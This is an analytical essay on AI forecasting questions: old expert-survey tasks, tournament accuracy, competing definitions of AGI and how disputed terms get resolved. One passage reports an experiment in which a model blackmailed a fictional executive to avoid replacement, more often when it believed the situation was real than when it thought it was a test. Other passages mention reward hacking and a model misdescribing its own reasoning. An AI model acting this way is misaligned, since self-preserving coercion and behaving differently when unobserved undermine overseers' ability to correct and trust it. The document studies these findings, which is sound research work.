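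The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned the longest list, *AI safety forecasting questions* (December 2023). The list gives each question one to three stars for importance. It marks some of the three-star questions as fit for a forecasting tournament and others as possibly unresolvable or too difficult to resolve, but calls the boundary fairly arbitrary.

Two of their questions are almost identical. One asks how many AI labs, by January 2026, will have let the Alignment Research Center's evaluation project examine a model before its release. The other asks how many labs will *publicly be known* to have done so. The writers marked the first as hard or impossible to resolve, because labs might keep such tests secret, and the second as ready for a tournament. In December 2023, the project became an independent organisation called METR. A very literal resolver could say that the project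 no longer existed, but most would count METR's evaluations.

### What happened to the 2016 tasks

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 tasks in February 2023. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of them, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The interval is wide because many of the rulings were debatable. He estimated that the experts had expected about 9.

AI progress in poker was much as the experts had expected. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that by early 2020 an AI could play well enough to win the World Series of Poker. In July 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook announced that their program Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Pluribus never entered the World Series, but the question was only whether an AI could play well enough to win.

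Another task was to write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. The experts gave AI an even chance of doing this by early 2026. Levermore ruled that AI had not done it by February 2023, but two weeks after he published his assessment, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top mark on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. In 2016, a plagiarism detector was a program that looked for copied text. Some schools now also use programs that try to spot AI writing, and a resolver who counted those would make the task harder than it was meant to be.

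The experts were much too pessimistic about mathematics. They gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, by about 2050. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90. The problems had been public for a year, so someone resolving the question strictly might have waited for a new exam.

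The StarCraft task was to beat the best human players of StarCraft 2 at least half the time, and the forecast gave AI an even chance of doing so by mid-2022. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in private matches in December 2018 but lost a live exhibition game to one of them the next month. Later in 2019 it reached the top 0.2% of ranked players, and DeepMind then largely moved on to other work. The blog post *Atari early* concluded that AI was close but had not met the prediction exactly as stated, and Levermore also ruled that AI had not met it.

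Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, forecast that a bot using deep learning would finish third or better in an annual StarCraft tournament. The best one came fourth, so he ruled his forecast barely false. On a looser reading, he could have ruled it true, since deep learning was doing well on parts of the game. Naming a measure gave him a clear answer, even if the difference between third and fourth place hardly matters.

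Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, was expected to be one of the easiest tasks. The experts gave AI an even chance of beating the best humans within three years, but Levermore still judged the task unmet after more than six. According to the 2019 database, few researchers were interested in the yearly Angry Birds contest and results had even declined, so predicting superhuman play mostly meant predicting whether anyone with enough money and skill would try. *Atari early* notes that the contest's website cited the survey as pressure to do better, so the forecast may have slightly raised its own chance of coming true.

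The survey called a task feasible when one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year *if it chose to*, a condition that was meant to exclude lack of interest. But if no lab tries, nobody knows whether one could have succeeded. Levermore therefore asked whether anyone had publicly done the task, and he notes that this probably undercounts feasible tasks. Someone could have settled the question at the time by paying a lab to try, but much of that evidence is now lost. Success at Angry Birds today, for example, would not show that the task was feasible in 2019.

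### How good the forecasts were

Levermore gave the experts' median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. A forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that Levermore ruled achieved, would have scored almost as well, at 0.215. That comparison is a little unfair to the experts, since nobody knew the share in 2016, and Levermore rounded most of their forecasts down to the nearest probability they had stated, which made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. The experts did have some idea which tasks would come first. When Levermore randomly reassigned their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, though he did this only once.

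The experts' score also depends on rulings about which tasks AI has achieved. After publishing, Levermore changed his mind about StarCraft and about whether AI could explain its own moves in games, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. One reader, commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a copy of Levermore's post, favoured ruling the explanation task achieved because, at least until it started making impossible moves, ChatGPT had explained all its moves to him in a game of chess.

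Grading predictions only as true or false leaves no way to record this kind of doubt. When Stuart Armstrong organised volunteers to grade the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, he let them answer "cannot decide", so the results at least show how many predictions were too vague to judge.

Even the experts' dates depended on how the survey worded the question. When the question was how many years it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song, the median answer was ten. When the question was how likely this was within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. Grace and colleagues averaged the two kinds of answer, whereas Levermore graded only the first.

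*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey that asked about all 32 tasks again with only minor edits, including any that AI had arguably achieved already. The expected dates had moved a year earlier on average since 2022, although they had moved later for 11 tasks. Repeating the questions makes it possible to compare answers over time, but it also keeps the focus on what seemed interesting in 2016. By this report's count, 8 of the 32 tasks involve playing games or explaining play. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol two months before the 2016 survey began.

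### The 2023 list after nearly three years

*AI safety forecasting questions* asks when an AI will first reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for high-school students, and gives the question one star, its lowest rating. About seven months later, in July 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its systems had scored 28 out of 42, which was enough for silver. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems spent up to three days on a problem, while contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. The question sets no time limit, so the result probably counts.

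"When will a model score the maximum possible score on the MMLU?" is also clear, but it is still open and may remain so. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. To get full marks, a model would have to reproduce the mistakes in the answer key, which would suggest that it had access to the key.

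Another question is when an AI will solve one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the six, using an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The question doesn't specify whether a claim is enough or who has to accept it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for each problem, requires that a solution has been in print for two years and that mathematicians generally accept it. By that standard the question can be resolved, but this result could not resolve it before late 2028, even if it is a complete and correct solution.

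By this report's count, four of the eight questions followed here from the two lists have resolved more or less as their writers meant (poker, the history essay, the Putnam and the Olympiad silver). StarCraft, Angry Birds and MMLU are unsettled and no longer very informative about AI progress. Nobody formally annulled them, but neither list had a resolver who could have. These proportions are not an estimate for the lists as a whole, because the questions were chosen for being instructive and easy to trace.

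### Questions that mattered in 2026

It is harder to check whether the lists contained the questions people later cared about. Three such questions are how long a task an AI can complete on its own, whether models behave worse when they think nobody is watching, and how to count a model's cheating in a capability test.

The 2023 list came close to the first with a question about when mainstream media will credibly report that a language model worked continuously on a task and completed it after writing as much as a person would in a week, a month or six months. The thresholds are in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, and are based on a person writing 100 words a minute for eight hours a day, which makes about 60,000 tokens a day and 420,000 a week. But a model that writes 60 tokens a second produces 420,000 in under two hours, so the lower thresholds became easy to reach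 without the model doing anything like a week's work. METR avoids this problem by measuring how long the same task takes a skilled human.

The 2020 research agenda suggested collecting data on human performance that forecasters could easily compare with machine performance, a more general version of METR's idea. The experts rated this very feasible (4.15) but less important than the average question (3.52, against 3.83). They gave an even lower importance score, 3.34, to the question of how language processing would affect AI capabilities, in the year that OpenAI released GPT-3. Only nine people rated either question, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that a low score does not mean a question is unimportant.

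The second question appears almost word for word on the 2023 list, which asks whether a leading lab will report a model that behaves worse "when and because" it thinks it isn't being observed, with 2025 as the first deadline. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company's model Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This is good evidence for "when" but weaker evidence for "because", since something in the model's reasoning may have made it both more likely to suspect a test and less likely to blackmail anyone. Believing that a situation is real is also not quite the same as believing that nobody is watching. The list leaves such ambiguities to a panel, which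 could reasonably rule either way.

None of the lists seems to have anticipated the third question very well. The 2023 list asks whether there will be a benchmark for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. But such a benchmark wouldn't settle whether a cheating run on another test counts as a success, a failure or neither. The 2019 database describes a related problem, that the best program on a benchmark may have adapted to the benchmark without mastering the underlying skill. It says it has no good default way to resolve questions in that case.

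One reasonable test of whether an old question anticipated a later one is whether answering the old question would also answer the later one. By that test and this report's count, the lists anticipated one of the three later questions, the one about unobserved behaviour. A different choice of three could have produced a different result. Any such judgement can easily be too generous, because anyone who knows what happened will recognise it in an old question, or too strict, if the later question is described so narrowly that no earlier one could match it.

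The reasons questions were missing are more useful for assessing Rescher's argument. None of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey involves cheating, although *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published that June while the survey was still running, has a whole section on reward hacking. People in 2016 could also have asked how long a job an AI could do unsupervised. These gaps resemble Pasteur's chickens more than the ancient sword, because people had the concepts but didn't ask the questions or didn't think them important. Over ten years, at least, lack of attention seems to have been the main reason questions were missing.

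### A clear question with a bad forecast

Even when a list includes the right question, people may not forecast it well. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. Some were experts and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they spent four months discussing the questions in teams and revising their forecasts, and could win prizes for good explanations. They made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

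One question was when an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a score of 35 out of 42, enough for gold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group of forecasters had assigned to this result and to the results on three AI benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks are MATH, which consists of competition problems, and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts.

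| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Olympiad figures would get Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84 if treated as yes-or-no forecasts, where 1 is the worst possible score. But the question itself was mostly sound. It was about a famous contest with published problems and a known marking scheme, and the institute could resolve it within three years.

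Progress in language models drove the results in all four rows, so they amount to one surprise, and one surprise doesn't show that a forecaster is bad. The AI experts were also a small group. Hadshar reports that only five of them answered one of the long-term AI questions and nine answered another.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it actually cost $7.50. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than either assuming that nothing would change or extending the current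 trend.

The institute had hoped that the short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. He has no marking scheme for deciding that, as Olympiad judges do for awarding medals. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will have affirmed it, and the AI experts gave 9%.

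## Terms without a settled meaning: general intelligence, understanding, human level

Question writers can avoid defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) by asking whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that it exists. But most people who ask about AGI want to know about the machines themselves, and that answer depends on what the term means. In September 2026, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive both said that AGI had arrived, while others looked at the same test results and disagreed. If a question had read only "Will AGI exist by the end of 2026?", its resolver would have had no criteria for deciding who was right.

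### Three ways a word can fail

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where even someone who knows all the facts can't say whether it applies. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. AI models also improve in steps, and it is hard to say which step made them generally intelligent. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced "the AGI era" while accepting that people might date it from "this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

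A vague term causes problems only when the outcome is a borderline case. "Will AGI exist by 2100?" may be easy to resolve even if people never agree on when AGI began. "In which year will AGI first exist?" is much more vulnerable to this problem, because if AGI arrives gradually, some years will be borderline. It usually helps to set a threshold, such as completing a stated share of the tasks on a specified list.

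The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a different gap, which he called open texture, in his 1945 paper *Verifiability*. Suppose a creature looks and behaves like a cat, then grows to a gigantic size. The usual definitions of "cat" don't settle whether it is still one, because nobody had such a case in mind. He thought most empirical terms have open texture, since we can't list in advance everything that might turn up.

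Memory is a good example from AI. Psychologists designed memory tests for people, who keep their memories in their heads. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC Prize's tests of OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses, meaning the software around a model in a test. One harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, while the other also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Someone who asked in 2015 whether a machine would "remember what it learned the day before" probably wouldn't have thought to specify whether a file counts as memory if other software saves it and gives it back to the machine.

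W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) discusses words such as "art" and "democracy". People agree that these words name something valuable but disagree about which features matter most, and each side has reasons. Setting a threshold doesn't resolve such a disagreement, because it is about what to measure.

Much the same is true of "general intelligence". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that this definition contains a value judgement, since what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She asked why economic value should set the threshold at all. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzle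 tests for AI, instead defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that was very good at office work but slow to learn might meet OpenAI's definition and not ARC Prize's, even if both abilities were measured precisely.

### How much the definition moves a forecast

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose prose was mostly drafted by language models, lists eight definitions of AGI and related terms. One requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another requires it to automate all or nearly all of AI research, and a third requires it to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

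Forecasts can differ by decades depending on the definition used. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median year for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. In the survey a year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fact that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked when machines *could be built* to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and it told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better, they should be able to do every occupation, and the occupation date should be no later than the task date. Much of the 69-year gap therefore seems to come from how people react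 to the words "task" and "occupation", and little of it from any difference between the two events.

The RAND report contains a similar slip. It describes "high-level machine intelligence", the survey's name for the 2047 milestone, as outperforming humans at every task in one place, but elsewhere uses an older definition, carrying out most professions at least as well as a typical human. A machine that was an average accountant, nurse and lawyer, and average at most other jobs, would meet the older definition but fall far short of the first.

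People also use "AGI" to refer to different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when ordinary products use it, and when it has a measurable effect on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, though software spreads much faster than electric motors.

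How people define general intelligence affects where they look for evidence of it. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, would look at real interest rates, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real rates. They have risen by three or four points since 2021 but are still far below the roughly 10% that he thinks talk of explosive growth implies. Interest rates are evidence of what investors expect from the economy, and a machine could match a person on every mental test without changing them.

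Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who use the same data and definition still forecast very different dates. Agreeing on definitions would therefore remove only part of the disagreement, but a forecast can't be scored until people agree on what its terms mean.

### Whether AGI already exists

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The paper bases its test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. It divides intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing long-term memories.

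Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the ten abilities equally and to add up the scores. Adding lets strength in mathematics make up for having no memory. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, would have given GPT-5 a total of zero because it scored zero on one ability. These choices matter a great deal for a question such as "Will any model score 80% by 2027?" They don't affect whether a model gets full marks overall, because that requires full marks on all ten abilities.

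Four months later, four researchers at American universities argued in the journal *Nature* that the wait was over. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, concluded that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist, in a passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes how they got there. They look for increasingly demanding evidence, as people do when judging each other, instead of a single decisive test:

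- The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation, about what a Turing test checks.
- The next is expert work, such as gold-medal olympiad results and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.
- The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans ever achieve.

They judge that the leading language models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third for general intelligence, since we consider people generally intelligent even if they never revolutionise a science.

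That last point is hard to dispute, but *A Definition of AGI* also uses an ordinary human standard, the well-educated adult, and GPT-5 did not meet it. The two groups disagree mainly about gaps in ability. Chen and colleagues accept an uneven system if its strengths are broad enough, while Hendrycks and colleagues require every ability to be present. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the *Nature* comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and finds the question itself more troubling than the argument.

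In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues reach their answer by redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that good scores on known tests are weak evidence of this competence. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of language models, is also one of the many co-authors of *A Definition of AGI*.

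The dispute resumed on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The company made no formal claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here, or close. Anyone resolving a question based on "OpenAI's position" would have had to choose among these three.

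A few days later, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with Astra, which OpenAI trained on Nvidia chips. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he didn't mention that test in September. Roytburg quotes an analyst who calls an Astra-built company of that size "a hypothetical" until somebody sees one. Marcus complained that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and asked whether he had a financial incentive.

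ARC Prize, whose scores OpenAI was celebrating, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had warned when it launched the test that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it pointed out that the puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Knoop did not rule out in that remark that Astra is AGI, or specify what further evidence would change his mind.

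Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but suspected that it would have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. He pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024, and said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. They include writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Roytburg presents the list to make the well-educated adult standard concrete. But hardly any well-educated adults can write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, so that item is much more demanding than the definition.

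Within days, Business Today reported that Marcus had said Astra met one or two points of a ten-point definition. If this was the same list, which Marcus helped write, the count had already changed.

### Disputes about the word

In his 1907 lectures *Pragmatism*, William James describes campers arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks round a tree while the squirrel clings to the trunk and moves so that the trunk is always between them. The campers agreed about where the man and the squirrel had been at every moment, so no further observation could settle the argument. James told them that the answer depends on what "go round" means. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means getting behind it at some point.

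If two people agree on everything an AI system does, and on everything it would do in other circumstances, but still disagree, their dispute is about the word or about something that behaviour doesn't show. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), suggests they can find out which by banning the disputed word and seeing what disagreement is left.

A fair amount of the Astra dispute doesn't depend on the word "AGI". Marcus wants to know how robust the model's abilities are outside puzzles and other tasks with checkable answers, which more testing can show. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure someone would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Testing Astra and a few eight-year-olds on an agreed list of trivial things might settle that quickly.

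If Brockman and ARC Prize agreed on how Astra would do at every job and every puzzle, the only thing left to decide would be whether to call it AGI. The label can still matter, because people write contracts and raise money based on it, but learning more about Astra wouldn't help anyone decide whether to use it.

### "Does the model understand?"

Quattrociocchi and colleagues raise a harder case, because part of their complaint is about what happens inside the model. The question "Does the model understand?" can be about the model's behaviour or its inner states, and people often switch between the two meanings without noticing.

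On the behavioural reading, somebody understands a text if they can do things such as answer new questions about it, paraphrase it, notice when someone misstates it and apply it to an unfamiliar case. A question writer can turn this into a test with a pass mark. QuALITY, the reading test in the 2022 forecasting tournament, is a rough version, and the forecasting questions about it resolved.

On the other reading, good answers are only a sign of understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he produces perfect answers by following rules for matching symbols to symbols. Searle held that neither the man nor the whole room understands Chinese. If he was right, no test of answers alone could settle whether a model understands.

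Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue more modestly that similar behaviour can come from quite different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen, which doesn't show that they could reason about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a more recent comparison of how language models and humans judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but stayed confident when people withheld judgment because the evidence was thin. This difference is real, but researchers found it by examining confidence as well as verdicts, and both are behaviour. It is therefore a stronger reason to improve behavioural tests than to abandon them.

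Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could then work out which discs lay where from the model's internal activity. When they altered this internal record of the board, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. People who had only watched the model play could have disagreed about whether it tracked the board or had just learned which moves tend to follow which. The experiment gave strong evidence that it tracked the board.

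Evidence about a model's internal workings can also contradict the model's own description of them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

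These results are good support for the view that evidence from inside a model can settle questions about its inner states, provided the question specifies the state, as in "Does the model keep a record of the board that its moves depend on?" The opposing view is that no such finding can settle whether the model understands. Searle could accept every result about Othello and reply that the record is just more symbols. Nobody knows in detail what understanding consists of in a human brain, so there is also little to compare the findings with.

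If two people agree about all of a model's behaviour and internal workings but still disagree about whether it understands, they are arguing about the word, or about whether any experience lies behind the workings, which is close to du Bois-Reymond's riddle. A question about experience may be unresolvable in principle. A question about a stated mechanism is only hard to resolve, though for Astra it is harder than necessary for outsiders, because ARC Prize could not see the reasoning state that OpenAI's software preserved.

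### Resolving under several definitions

When people can't agree on a definition, a question writer can list the acceptable definitions, have the resolver rule under each, and report an answer only if all the rulings agree. Under a similar approach in philosophy, set out in Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

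*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) judges AGI claims under several families of definition. It concludes that the systems in the 2025 study don't qualify under the family based on human mental tests, because that definition requires parity across all the abilities and the systems' results are too uneven. It also notes that the definition doesn't state whether a system may rely on a person's prompts. Each definition on a list therefore needs its own resolution criteria, because the definition can itself be vague.

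Suppose the question had been "Was GPT-6 Astra AGI at the end of September 2026?" and would have resolved to No if nobody had shown that Astra met the definition.

| Definition | Evidence | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one of multi-step workflows | No, though neither test covers most work |
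| Full marks on ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 scored 57%; Astra needs a scoring of its own | No, until a scoring shows otherwise |
| Learns any skill a person can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | ARC Prize does not claim it | No |
| Adequate conversation and expert work in several fields (Chen and colleagues) | They judged that earlier models already qualified | Yes |

The rulings are split, so the resolver would report that the definitions disagree. All four would give No for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic for a page, and presumably Yes for a machine that did every job and learned every skill better than people. The method therefore gives a clear answer in extreme cases but not in the intermediate ones, which people still argue about.

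Whoever draws up the list has a lot of power over the result. Without the last row, for example, the answer would be a unanimous No. A single unreasonably strict definition could block a Yes forever. The list therefore has to be final before forecasting starts, and it needs a rule for inclusion, perhaps that a definition must have been in print and in use by people other than its inventors.

Splits may also be common, and annulling them distorts the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives three definitions a 90%, 60% and 30% chance of being met by 2030, and anything that meets a stricter definition also meets the looser ones. Then there is a 30% chance of a unanimous Yes, a 10% chance of a unanimous No, and a 60% chance of a split. If the site annuls splits, only the unanimous outcomes count, and the best forecast becomes 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. A newspaper would report a 75% chance of AGI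 by 2030, although the forecaster gives a unanimous Yes only a 30% chance. A better approach is to let forecasters bet on "the definitions disagree" as a third answer. The site can also score the forecasts under each definition separately, so that it can still see who was right about each one after a split.

### Whether a precise substitute changes the subject

All of this replaces a loose word with exact ones. Rudolf Carnap recommended doing so for science in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), as physicists did when they replaced "warm" with temperature. P. F. Strawson objected that this doesn't solve problems about the everyday concept, just as someone who says he wishes he understood the human heart may not want a textbook on physiology.

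Strawson's objection partly applies to AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting platform has to choose concrete, checkable criteria for AGI, and that these narrow the target. Narrower targets are easier to reach, so platforms probably give earlier dates than surveys that use a broader idea. On Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria that are easier to meet than many common definitions. Anyone who quotes 2033 as the date when machines will match people in general is using the answer to a narrower question, much as a poll on Congress's approval rating measures popularity instead of how well Congress does its job.

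But the objection assumes that the original question had an answer, which the substitute fails to capture. For "AGI" this is doubtful. Once people have settled what a system can do at work, how fast it learns and which mental abilities it lacks, there may be no further fact about whether it is *really* generally intelligent. Asking several precise questions then loses less than asking one, because the answers show which parts of the loose idea occur together in a system and which don't. The objection is stronger for "understand", because someone who asks whether there is any experience behind a model's answers is asking about something definite that a reading test doesn't address.

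It also helps to find out why a person is asking. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. They add that dangerous abilities, in cyberattacks for example, may arrive before AGI under any definition. An official who has to protect a power grid would find it more useful to ask whether an AI can break into one, which doesn't require agreement on what general intelligence is.

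## Questions whose terms are left to later judges

A question writer who can't define AGI today can name people to decide, at the deadline, whether it exists. In this approach, called delegated resolution, the writer chooses the judges, the date and the voting rule now, and the judges decide using what they know by then. Legislators do much the same when they require "reasonable care" and leave courts to decide what that means for a surgeon or a driver.

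Delegation suits terms with open texture, because the judges can look at a strange case before they rule on it. But it fits awkwardly with a Metaculus principle that everyone should understand, both beforehand and afterward, which outcomes count, because forecasters may know beforehand only who will decide.

### A standing council

The group behind the 2019 question database also launched a trial council of AI researchers to rule on difficult questions for any forecasting site. The council was to have at least five members from a range of organisations, who would meet about once a quarter and settle a batch of questions by majority vote. They would not have to give reasons, but the group would add their verdicts to its dictionary of AI terms to guide later cases.

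The founders wanted the council to settle things such as:

- whether somebody could have built a system that nobody tried to build
- whether a result on a new test matches one on a test that researchers have abandoned
- what a term like "hard-coded domain knowledge" covers
- how plausible a line of research looks a few years later.

Suppose forecasters in 2000 ask whether a program will play superhuman Othello by 2020 after learning only from games against itself, and nobody tries to write one. A strict resolver has to answer No. The council would instead consider whether the technology of 2020 would almost certainly have been good enough to do it. Some questions in the database could also resolve Yes on such a judgment. For example, a question about a high-school mathematics exam could resolve Yes if a model passed or if a council thought it 95% likely that a competent lab could build one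 that would pass.

*AI safety forecasting questions* relies on a similar council for many of its questions. One is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. The writers expect that China won't disclose the figure, so the council would give its best estimate. They also consider having a council rule on how much extinction risk a training run of a given size would pose, but admit that the council might know no more than the forecasters, who would then be predicting another group's guess.

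### Three judges or a large panel

Metaculus's question on the first general AI system uses judges more sparingly. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the criteria, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions
- average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject
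- solve 90% of a set of programming interview problems at the first attempt.

The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system, when its developers credibly state that they have one, or when a committee votes that one exists. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith.

Because the criteria are mostly written down, the committee has fairly little to decide. Its verdict applies from the date the system was first publicly described, so judges who meet in 2034 can rule that the system existed in 2031. Forecasters therefore don't have to guess how long the judges will take. But the author chooses the other two judges, and the criteria include no replacement for him, even though the question could stay open for decades.

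The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. For the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants forecast whether more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

The panelists must define AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post sets a stricter standard, describing a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. The panelists therefore still need to know which version to apply.

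The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100. If they do, the median expert expects agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

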